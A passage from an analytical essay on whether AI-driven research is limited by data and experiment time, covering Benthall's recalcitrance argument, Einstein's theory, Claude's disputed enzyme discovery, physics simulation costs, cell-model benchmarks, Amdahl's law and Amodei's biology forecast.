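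The two pictures that titotal invited readers to study also came from computer graphics code that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that confidently derived general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them. As some readers objected, real photographs contain more information, such as slight colour fringes that reveal something about light. But a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, which is a poor basis for reconstructing physics.

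As titotal acknowledges, no real AI would be this short of data. It would start with the scientific literature, including centuries of experiments that isolated one variable at a time.

### Can a mind improve its own predictions?

Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turns the need for data into an argument against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and soon far surpasses humanity. He starts from Bostrom's formula for how fast an AI's intelligence *I* grows:

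d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *O* is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and *R* is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If *O* rises in proportion to *I* while *R* stays fixed, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to *I* as well, the two cancel, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Benthall then argues that *R* is high for at least one essential skill:

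1. An AI that becomes more intelligent in some domain must become better at predicting things in it.
2. Prediction means applying Bayes' rule, and its quality depends on four factors: how accurately the AI computes, how fast it computes, its prior beliefs and its data.
3. It can't compute more accurately than perfectly, or faster than its hardware allows.
4. It can't intelligently improve its prior beliefs by itself, because the prior is whatever it believes before learning from data.
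5. It can't get better data without interacting with the world.
6. So an AI can't easily improve its predictions by modifying itself, and an intelligence explosion that relies on this is very unlikely.

The third step shows that there is a ceiling, but not that any AI is near it. Applying Bayes' rule exactly is far too slow for most real problems. With 100 possible causes, each present or absent, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Every practical system therefore takes shortcuts, and a better shortcut can improve predictions enormously with the same data and hardware. In the example of the machine that prints the digits of π, someone who recognises the number goes from guessing one digit in ten correctly to predicting every digit, without any new observation.

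The fourth step is true of Benthall's idealised agent, which has already assigned a probability to every hypothesis, but no real reasoner has done that. Before 1915, nobody had assigned general relativity a probability, because nobody had thought of it. When Einstein thought of it, he improved on everyone's starting beliefs through reasoning.

The fifth step, about getting data, is the strongest, but it doesn't address how hard data are to get. Benthall lists this difficulty as unknown and says it depends on the AI's surroundings. Growth would slow if each new piece of useful data were harder to find than the last, but he doesn't show that this is so. It seems least likely in programming, the skill an AI would most need for improving itself, because a program can be run and checked in seconds. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive, but it does give a good reason to ask what data and hardware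 an AI can reach. That reason supports his proposal to focus policy on access to data better than it supports his dismissal of the risk.

### Einstein, Mercury and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares give a better example than the apple in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that general relativity went eight years without being tested on new data. Then, on 29 May 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse to see how far the Sun's gravity bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait didn't hold up any real progress, because careful thinkers already knew that the theory was right. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had recorded long before.

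Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse, not eight. The eight-year gap is from 1911, when he published a prediction based on only part of the theory. He predicted then that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), roughly half the 1.75 arcseconds that general relativity gives, because he had left out the curvature of space.

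So if the astronomers had tested Einstein's idea promptly, they would have found him wrong. A German expedition set out to photograph the eclipse of August 1914 in Crimea, but the First World War broke out and the Russians detained its members. With clear skies and no war, it could have measured about twice the bending that Einstein then expected. He corrected the mistake the following year without any eclipse data, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But anyone who had trusted the 1911 argument because it was elegant would have been wrong by a factor of two.

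The orbit of Mercury is stronger support for their case. The planet's closest point to the Sun advances slightly with each orbit, and by 1859 Urbain Le Verrier had found that it advances faster than Newton's theory allows. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds per century. Le Verrier suspected an unseen planet near the Sun, which was a sensible guess because in 1846 he had explained an oddity in Uranus's orbit the same way, and astronomers had promptly found Neptune where he told them to look. A hidden planet and a new law of gravity could both explain Mercury's orbit, and the planet seemed more plausible beforehand, although it was the wrong explanation. Astronomers stopped believing in the planet only after decades of looking for it.

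Einstein's theory gave 43 arcseconds with no adjustable numbers. A 1913 version had given 18, so the match was not guaranteed. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that scientists discounted this success because the observations were older than the theory. They see the rule that only new observations count as a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias or cheating. They are right that the age of a measurement doesn't affect how well a theory predicts it, but it does matter how many theories someone tried before finding one that fitted.

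The match was worth roughly 3.3 bits of evidence. In 1915 the measured value was uncertain by about 5 arcseconds either way, so if a wrong theory were equally likely to give any value between 0 and 100, it would have a one in ten chance of matching by luck, and log₂ 10 is about 3.3. This is good evidence for a theory that was one of two or three serious candidates, but weak evidence for one picked from a thousand. General relativity was one of only a few serious candidates because Einstein had already ruled out most alternatives on other grounds. His theory had to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak, fit what experiments had shown about light, and make objects of every material fall at the same rate, which physicists had tested very precisely. The data he worked from had taken generations of experiments to collect, though Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as very little.

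The eclipse results agreed less precisely with general relativity than the supplement says. The two expeditions reported 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, each with a sizeable margin of error, which was good enough to favour the predicted 1.75 over half that value. Without the eclipse, physicists would still have had a strong case for the theory, but a less secure one.

Unlike Einstein, particle physicists mostly have no unexplained measurement to work from, and Amodei uses them as his example of people who lack data rather than intelligence. They have many ingenious theories about what lies beyond the known particles, but the theories agree on nearly everything that existing machines can measure and differ mainly at energies no collider has reached. The second term in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps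 by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. A superintelligence might still find some overlooked oddity in old collider data, but it couldn't examine the vast majority of collisions, which detectors discard almost immediately because nobody could store them all.

### The enzyme in the database

Biology has far more data than anyone has looked at. Scientists have sequenced DNA from soil, seawater and many other places, but they know the functions of only a fraction of the genes. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI model Claude had found a new enzyme system in such data "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

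Some 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic estimates that this would take an expert weeks or months. In a virus that infects bacteria, one copy noticed a row of repeated DNA segments beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports, so Anthropic claims to have discovered only the row of repeats and a second protein whose function nobody knows.

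In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's paper on the work, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why others could have missed the pattern. Ordinary search programs sort genes by features that someone specified in advance, so they pass over oddities that nobody thought to specify. Experts notice such oddities when they read the sequences themselves, but no expert can read a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Singling out one of those groups takes only about 31 bits. The database already contained the information, but the labour to go through it was lacking.

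Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed that the discovery was new. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, he said that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years and had found the associated repeats more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published this, but it had regularly used Claude for the past three years to write code and draft papers. Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes, and had described his analysis of a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria. Claude later used the same experiment as evidence that the viruses make RNA from the repeats. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on the material he shared. Anthropic answered that it doesn't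 train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

Mestre has since become more cautious. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him as saying he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He now thinks the company's scientists more likely gave the search more direction and prior knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests. The Irish Times reports that the scientists supplied five example enzymes but didn't publish their exact instructions. Without those instructions and a full record of the search, outsiders can't tell how much Claude worked out for itself.

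If Mestre's findings did reach Claude, the 21 hours don't measure how fast an AI can discover things. But his account still supports the idea that old data hold undiscovered patterns, because he found the repeats partly by reanalysing other people's 2022 experiment. The two sides disagree about who noticed the pattern first and with how much help.

Neither side has established what the system does. Amodei has said it may be a new way of editing genes. But Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN in a report carried by Scripps News that the results don't yet demonstrate gene editing. Initial experiments by Anthropic's human scientists suggest the system could be programmable, like CRISPR. Finding out what it does will take more laboratory work, because several possible functions would leave the same repeats in the same place in the DNA.

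## Simulation in place of experiment

A reasoner that lacks data may try to compute them by simulation, which means working out what a model implies instead of observing the real system. A model is a set of rules for how the system changes, together with numbers for its starting state and properties. If simulations were accurate enough and required little enough computation, a mind with a large computer would rarely need a laboratory.

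A simulation works out the consequences of a model, which may surprise even the person who wrote it. It can't show that the model is true or supply a number that nobody has measured. Suppose an epidemic starts with one case. If cases double every three days, there will be about a million after 60 days. If they double every four days, there will be about 33,000. Both calculations are correct, but only data from real patients can show which doubling time is right. The calculations do help in deciding what to measure, because they show how much the doubling time matters.

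One commenter in an online discussion of Amodei's essay asks what experiments could add in principle, since the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. Another replies that the laws describe how things change, not how they start, so even someone with unlimited computing power would need to know what a dog is before saying anything useful about one. titotal, who replied to Yudkowsky's apple claim, gives a similar example in a follow-up essay on computational physics. An AI with only a week of chat logs must guess a password, and learns from a note that the password is the name of titotal's first cat. Modelling the character of titotal's parents wouldn't help, because they adopted the cat from someone else.

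Kelly makes a different objection in his essay on The Technium. He accepts that simulated cells will run much faster than real ones, but he argues that testing the models must still proceed at the pace of real cells. He is right about effects that only appear slowly and that nobody understands step by step. If a drug causes cancer after 20 years for unknown reasons, a model that predicts this can't be trusted without long records. But when the laws are well tested, nobody has to wait for the whole process. Neptune takes 165 years to orbit the Sun, and it didn't complete its first orbit since its discovery until 2011. Astronomers trusted their forecasts of its position long before then because they had tested the same laws on faster planets.

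A validated model can also replace many later experiments. If researchers validate a model with 1,000 experiments and then use it to answer 100,000 questions that would each have needed an experiment, they run 99% fewer experiments. This reduction depends on the new questions being similar enough to the ones used to test the model.

### The cost of exactness

Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in ordinary matter, the Schrödinger equation, but an exact solution is far too expensive for all but the smallest systems. A particle with two possible states, "up" and "down", needs two numbers to describe it, one for each state. Two particles have four joint states, three have eight, and *n* have 2ⁿ. If 50 particles had never interacted, 100 numbers would be enough, because each particle could have its own description. Interaction links their states, so an exact description needs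 a number for every combination:

2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵

At 16 bytes each, these numbers would fill about 18 petabytes, and every extra particle doubles the storage. Describing 270 particles would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons require even more numbers, because each can be in many places. titotal gives the example of common salt, which has 28 electrons for each pair of atoms. With only 10 grid points in each of three dimensions, describing those 28 electrons takes 10^(3×28), or 10⁸⁴, numbers.

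These figures are for an arbitrary state. In many real materials, particles are strongly linked mainly to their neighbours, so physicists can use much shorter descriptions. A quantum computer could also represent 50 two-state particles with 50 qubits. But theorists have found quantum systems whose lowest-energy state would probably take even a quantum computer impossibly long to find.

Most researchers who compute the properties of materials use a method called density functional theory (DFT). It works with the density of electrons at each point instead of every combination of their positions. The theory would be exact if anyone knew the right formula for one term, which covers the subtler effects that electrons have on one another. Physicists approximate that term, and the size of the error depends on which property they compute. Distances between atoms are typically accurate to within a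 percent or two. The band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, is much harder to predict accurately. It affects the colour of an LED's light and how well a solar cell absorbs sunlight.

According to titotal, the simplest version of DFT often underestimates band gaps by a factor of two or more. A more accurate method, called GW, is still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide, and no current method can guarantee 1% accuracy for any given material. GW also takes longer to run, and its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, compared with the third power for simple DFT. If a calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute with DFT and 100 minutes with GW, one for 10,000 electrons takes two years with DFT and 19,000 years with GW.

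titotal expects some readers to reply that a superintelligence would find better approximations, and asks how they could know. There is a mathematical limit to the accuracy that a given amount of computing can buy. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that an efficient way to compute DFT's missing term exactly, for every system, would also solve a class of problems that most experts think is too hard even for quantum computers. So a universal, exact shortcut probably doesn't exist. But this leaves plenty of room for better approximations for the materials people care about, and as one commenter objected, the cost of today's best method says little about the lowest possible cost. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that they had trained a neural network, Skala, to approximate the missing term. For small molecules, it predicted the energy needed to pull the atoms apart about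 as accurately as chemists usually want, at roughly the cost of ordinary DFT. The training data came mostly from slower, more exact calculations, which is possible only because the underlying law is known.

Even a rough simulation can save many experiments. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 candidate materials have a useful property. Someone testing them at random would need about 100 tests for each success. If a simulation narrows the list to 1,000 and keeps 80 of the good ones, each success takes about 12 or 13 tests. titotal describes this kind of screening as a main use of computational physics. The simulation can be useful even if it is wrong about most of the materials it selects, because laboratory tests will reveal which ones lack the property.

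A plan that has to work on the first attempt has no such protection. titotal examines Yudkowsky's version of the mail-order protein story, in which the tiny machines kill everyone, and estimates a chance of over 99% that at least one step is beyond practical computation and so needs extensive experiments. This estimate rests on guesses about five steps, some outside titotal's field. titotal acknowledges that it applies only to that plan. An AI could look for a plan that depends less on exact simulation.

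### Computational irreducibility

For some processes, there may be no way to find the outcome in substantially fewer steps than running the process itself. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible. His standard examples are cellular automata made of a single row of black and white cells.

In the automaton Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the pattern starts from a single black cell, someone could find the colour of any cell in row 1,000,000 by working through a million rows. But a formula gives the answer by comparing two 20-digit binary numbers, so Rule 90 is reducible. Rule 30 is almost as simple, but its central column looks random and has no known shortcut. Wolfram suspects that none exists, but this was still unproved in 2019, when he offered a prize for settling the question.

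Mathematicians have proved that some problems can't be solved in far fewer steps than known methods take, but they constructed these problems for the purpose. The results are weaker for natural-looking systems. Matthew Cook proved that another automaton, Rule 110, can run any computer program, so no method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that if parallel computers could always jump far ahead in Rule 110, they could also greatly speed up every computation that ordinary computers do efficiently. Most computer scientists doubt that such a speedup is possible, but nobody has disproved it. I know of no proof that a cell, a brain or an economy is irreducible in Wolfram's sense.

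Such a proof might not matter much in practice. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some irreducible automata become predictable when an observer groups the cells into blocks and ignores fine detail, much as climate is more predictable than weather. Results about the hardest cases can also mislead. In the 1990s, mathematicians proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is, in simplified models, as hard as many problems with no known efficient solution. Real proteins still fold, often in less than a second, because evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably.

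Irreducibility concerns the number of steps in a process, so a computer could run an irreducible process faster than nature does, or much more slowly. Simulations of moving atoms usually advance about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, so simulating one second of a protein's motion takes 5 × 10¹⁴ steps. At 10,000 steps per second, that would take about 1,600 years.

### Protein structures

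In the story that Kelly quoted sceptically in 2008, the AI manages to "crack the protein folding problem for artificial proteins" within hours. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines the shape it folds into. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 came close to solving the prediction part of this problem for natural proteins. It did so at CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom and about a third of the next best team's error.

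AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. Its developers trained it on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over six decades, and it also compares related proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every measured structure. AlphaFold is the best example of a validated model replacing later experiments, though it hasn't replaced all of them. DeepMind and its partners rated about 35% of the predictions as highly accurate. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues found in 2023 that about a tenth of even the highest-confidence predictions had errors large enough to make the affected parts useless for detailed work such as drug design.

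AlphaFold showed that predicting a protein's structure doesn't require a new experiment for each protein. But it learned from decades of laboratory work, which supports Kelly's view of where knowledge comes from. A superintelligence might have managed with less data. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 proteins folding atom by atom, and most of them reached roughly the right shape. The simulations didn't need a library of known structures, although earlier experiments had helped to set the simulated forces between atoms. These were small proteins that fold unusually fast, and larger ones would have taken far more computing.

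The story also requires designing new proteins that perform a function, which is harder than predicting a protein's shape. Aureka (2026), a biotechnology company, describes a contest in which independent laboratories tested 511 antibodies that AI systems had designed or selected. Aureka's winning design bound its target about 2,000 times more tightly than the antibody it started from. The target, part of the coronavirus spike, is one of the most thoroughly studied proteins, and the organisers supplied extra laboratory data. The result shows that AI can improve an existing protein when data are plentiful. Designing proteins that assemble themselves into a working machine would also require predicting how they interact with each other and their surroundings.

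### Robots trained in simulation

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that thought can replace some tests. They note that AIs sometimes learn to control robots purely in simulation. In 2018 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. Running the simulation on thousands of processors provided about 100 years of practice in 50 hours.

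The simulator was inaccurate because nobody had measured the friction of every fingertip or the slack in every tendon. OpenAI varied these values at random during training so that the hand learned movements that worked across a wide range of them. The real robot hand then typically made 13 correct turns in a row before failing, compared with none when it was trained without the random variation. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend a similar tactic for experiments in general, which is to build something that works under all of the ten best guesses about how the world works. This makes up for a missing measurement only if the true value lies within the range covered and a single strategy works across that whole range.

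Real data still help when a system trains in simulation. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that Swift, a drone trained in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They had used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator. Swift can fail if conditions on the track look different from those in training.

### How cells respond to gene changes

Simulation has been much less successful with living cells, which are central to Kelly's argument. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven AI models on predicting how making some of a cell's genes more or less active affects its other genes. Five were foundation models, which learn from broad data on millions of cells. One test used data from an experiment in which researchers had increased the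 activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs.

A simple rule for predicting the effect of boosting two genes together is to add their separate effects. Suppose a third gene's activity is normally 5 on a logarithmic scale. If boosting gene A raises it to 6 and boosting gene B raises it to 5.5, the rule predicts 6.5 when both are boosted. All seven AI models made substantially larger errors than this rule. The rule can't predict interactions, where the combined effect differs from the sum, but the AI models were no better at finding these than a rule that always predicts no change. In a second test, on genes whose effects the AI models hadn't seen, none of the models tested consistently beat predicting the average result.

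Data from interventions did help. The best predictions in the second test came from a simple linear model trained on gene changes in a different cell line. Training on huge numbers of undisturbed cells added little, as we would expect given the limits of passive observation.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, but *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets and found similar problems. On most datasets, the predictions for unseen single genes had a correlation of more than 0.95 with the measured gene activity, but a prediction of no change also scores well because most genes barely respond. The best method's lists of the genes that responded most overlapped with the measured lists by 56% on average, and most other methods did much worse. No method worked consistently on new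 types of cell. The AI models do better under some other ways of scoring, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

Simple methods have also done well in public contests. More than 1,200 teams submitted results to the first Virtual Cell Challenge, and almost all had a higher average error than a simple baseline, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how one entrant led for a while with a method from 1970 and finished 15th.

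The second challenge was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines after seeing those cells only in their undisturbed state. Illumina, which is best known for DNA-sequencing machines, won using its own measurements of gene changes, from a collection planned to cover more than 200 cell lines. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments. Illumina's announcement doesn't compare its score with a simple baseline, so it is hard to know how much the field has improved.

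*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of progress. CellGemma, an AI model from Google DeepMind, was trained on 564 million cell profiles and the effects of 15,905 interventions. Its developers report that it captured 49% of the achievable signal in how gene activity changed, compared with 33% for an average-response baseline and 31% for the best comparable model. They then used it to search 15,000 compounds for any that might make thyroid cancer cells more vulnerable to immune therapy. Laboratory tests confirmed that some did, though the effects varied between cell lines. Independent researchers have yet to confirm the benchmark figures, but if they hold up, the failure of AI models to beat simple baselines in 2025 was not a permanent limit. CellGemma still misses about half of the achievable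 signal, and its developers use it to choose which experiments to run rather than as a replacement for them.

Poor measurements are part of the problem. Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, as Li and colleagues note, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after an intervention. Many current methods also miss more than half of a cell's RNA molecules, according to Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announced $1.8 billion in funding, data, computing and new measurement technology for cell models, of which Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta are together contributing $300 million. Companies with so much computing power and AI talent would have little reason to pay for measurements if they thought they could do without them.

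### Why some simulations work

Programmers could write down the laws of motion for a robot hand and generate as much simulated practice as they wanted. Exact calculations took too much computing power for most proteins, but laboratories had measured enough structures for an AI to learn the patterns. AI weather models also learned from decades of records.

People who model cells have had less of either advantage. A human cell contains roughly 10¹⁴ atoms, far too many to simulate from the laws of physics, and nobody has found simpler rules that predict its behaviour well. Existing measurements cover a tiny part of what a cell can do. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form some 200 million pairs, and the experiment with leukaemia cells tested 124 of those pairs.

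Quick checks also matter because they let people find and correct a model's mistakes. If a robot hand's grip fails, it drops the block within seconds or minutes. A test on cells usually takes days, and a test of whether a treatment slows human ageing could take decades.

More intelligence would help most where the governing laws are known, because a reasoner can invent a faster approximation and check it against a slower calculation without a laboratory. The reasoner would still need new measurements where the laws are unknown, though it might choose them better and so need fewer. A superintelligence would therefore probably replace experiments sooner in chemistry and engineering than in the study of slowly progressing diseases, where data are scarce and each check may take years.

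## How the time experiments take limits the speed of research

A trial that has to follow patients for two years cannot finish sooner, however fast the researchers think. How much a project gains from faster thinking therefore depends on how much of its time goes into thinking.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, with a share *f* spent on thinking and the remaining 1 − *f* on experiments. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, it takes only *f*/*s*, while the experiments take as long as before. The whole project is then faster by a factor of

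speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

In 1967, the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that the gain from speeding up one part of a computing task is limited by the time the rest takes. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the part that takes a fraction *f* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the overall speed-up approaches, but never exceeds, 1/(1 − *f*).

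In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare research to a shopping trip, where travel corresponds to thinking and time in the shop to experiments. The trip takes three hours, two of them spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72 minutes, making the trip 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so the trip can never become more than 3 times faster.

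The ceiling varies enormously with the share of thinking:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The share *f* is hard to measure in a real laboratory. Thinking counts towards it only if the project has to wait for that thinking. A biologist who plans her next experiment while her cells grow would finish no sooner if she planned faster. But some of the time a laboratory records as experiment is slow thinking, such as the week a finished culture sits in a freezer before anyone decides what to do with it.

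The formula also assumes that the number of experiments stays the same. Suppose a project needs 50 weeks of thinking and 25 two-week experiments, run one after another, for a total of 100 weeks. Thinking a thousand times faster would only cut the total to about 50 weeks. But if better planning also made 20 of the experiments unnecessary, the project would take about ten weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that very fast minds would spend most of their time waiting for results. They expect such minds to shorten the wait by replacing tests with thought and by finding tests that are quicker or can run at the same time.

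### When thought can replace experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input replaces another. If experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thought, researchers use σ% more thought per experiment. Inputs are complements if σ is below one, like planes and pilots, and substitutes if it is above one.

Let *T* be the amount of thought, *E* the amount of experiment and *Y* the research output, all starting at 1. If thought and experiment have equal weight, the standard formula is

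*Y* = (½*T*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

*Y* = 2 / (1/*T* + 1/*E*)

With *E* held at 1, ten times as much thought raises output to 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to just under 2. No amount can raise it past 2. These figures match the first row of the table because Amdahl's law is the special case in which σ is 0.5.

Output stays bounded whenever σ is below one, but the bound can be very high. With equal weights, it is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the starting output, which is 1.3 when σ is 0.25, 16 when σ is 0.8, and 512 when σ is 0.9. So even if thought and experiment are complements, extra thought could achieve a lot. However, approaching a high bound may take a great deal of thought. When σ is 0.8, a hundred times as much thought raises output only about fivefold. When σ is 2, there is no bound, and the same increase raises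 output about 30-fold.

People replace experiments with thought when experiments get expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes. Programmers run their code and fix whatever breaks, since a test costs almost nothing, whereas the designers of a probe spend years trying to get it right before launch. This shows that σ is above zero, but not by how much. If a test became 100 times more expensive relative to thought, a σ of 0.5 would mean ten times as much thought per test, and a σ of 2 would mean 10,000 times as much.

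### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By "powerful AI" he means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He expects this progress to include preventing or curing nearly all infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

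The speed-up formula allows a tenfold gain only if the work that doesn't get faster took up at most a tenth of the original time. If thinking speeds up 100 times rather than infinitely, the limit is about 9%. Biology is far from meeting this condition at present, so faster thinking alone can't deliver the tenfold gain Amodei forecasts. He writes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals months and those on people years. If a line of research takes ten years, six of them spent on experiments, those six years would have to shrink to less than one.

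Amodei doesn't claim that it can. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that runs experiments and invents new methods, and he bases the forecast on how biology has advanced in the past. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. His examples include gene editing with CRISPR, new kinds of microscope, cheap DNA sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and gives several reasons:

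- A tiny number of researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than long searches.
- Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.
- Successful projects often began as cheap side projects that few people believed in.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

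These reasons make it likely that talent matters, but they are far from ruling out other explanations. Researchers who succeed once get more money, better equipment and the best students, which helps them succeed again. Cheap side projects that failed are mostly forgotten, so the successes may make ingenuity without resources look more effective than it is.

The example of CRISPR supports Amodei less than he suggests. Japanese researchers noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but nobody knew they were part of an immune system. Three groups worked that out in 2005, when they found that the segments between the repeats matched viral DNA. They could do so only because other scientists had by then sequenced enough viruses to compare. Laboratory experiments confirmed the idea in 2007, and further experiments revealed the rest of the mechanism before researchers turned it into a tool in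 2012. A cleverer scientist might have saved several of those 25 years, but for much of that time the data needed didn't exist.

The size of the gain also depends on how the major discoveries relate to the rest of biology. Suppose they account for half of all progress, and AI makes them ten times as frequent without speeding up anything else. If the two halves add up independently, total progress is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 times as fast. If each discovery must instead be followed by ordinary work that takes as long as the discovery itself took before AI, and the next discovery can't start until that work is done, progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei's argument requires the rest of biology to speed up too, and he says that the rest "mostly" follows from the major discoveries.

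Progress also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of researchers. Economic models of research often allow for several people having the same idea, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does for AI research. If progress grew with the square root of research effort, ten times the progress would take 100 times the effort. With millions of AI copies available, that extra effort might be the easiest of the requirements to meet.

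Amodei doesn't forecast a hundredfold gain because some experiments have to follow others, and each takes a certain time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would average at least 100 years of progress per year, but the second leaves less time for the initial wait. If the first useful results require four year-long experiments in a row, they will take at least four years, however many laboratories there are. In a footnote, he adds that people might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without knowing it, because they would have to wait to see how long anyone lived.

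### Critics on both sides

Some readers think the forecast is far too modest. The LessWrong discussion *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes an interview in which Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that "at some level you just have to interact with the world". He also doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at problems in biology than 100 million geniuses. The critic who started the discussion replies that people already differ greatly in ability, even though their brains have much the same physical limits, and that scientific institutions have failed to work out important details of how common illnesses spread. Another participant calls Amodei's view extremely overconfident, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover with today's data and laboratories.

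These are reasons to expect that intelligence far beyond that of the best human scientists is possible, but the formula implies that it would make a vast difference only if it also reduced the time spent on experiments. If a tenth of the work can't get faster, making thought a million times faster instead of a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 10. A much greater intelligence might reduce experimental time by needing fewer experiments or building much faster equipment, but neither side has estimated how many experiments a cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, would need.

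The disagreement is also partly about what Amodei is forecasting. Later in the interview he said that AI that didn't have to care about people might go off to Mars and build its own society, whereas he wants to improve human society at a pace it can tolerate. He also writes in his essay that the pace he describes is probably close to the most society could absorb without extreme turbulence. His figure is therefore partly a view about how fast well-behaved AI should go, which makes it a poor guide to how fast a superintelligence could go if it didn't care about people.

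Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) makes the opposite criticism. It agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts slower progress, because human failings and existing laws and institutions seem to be tighter constraints than he allows. The history of drug development gives some idea of how tight they are.

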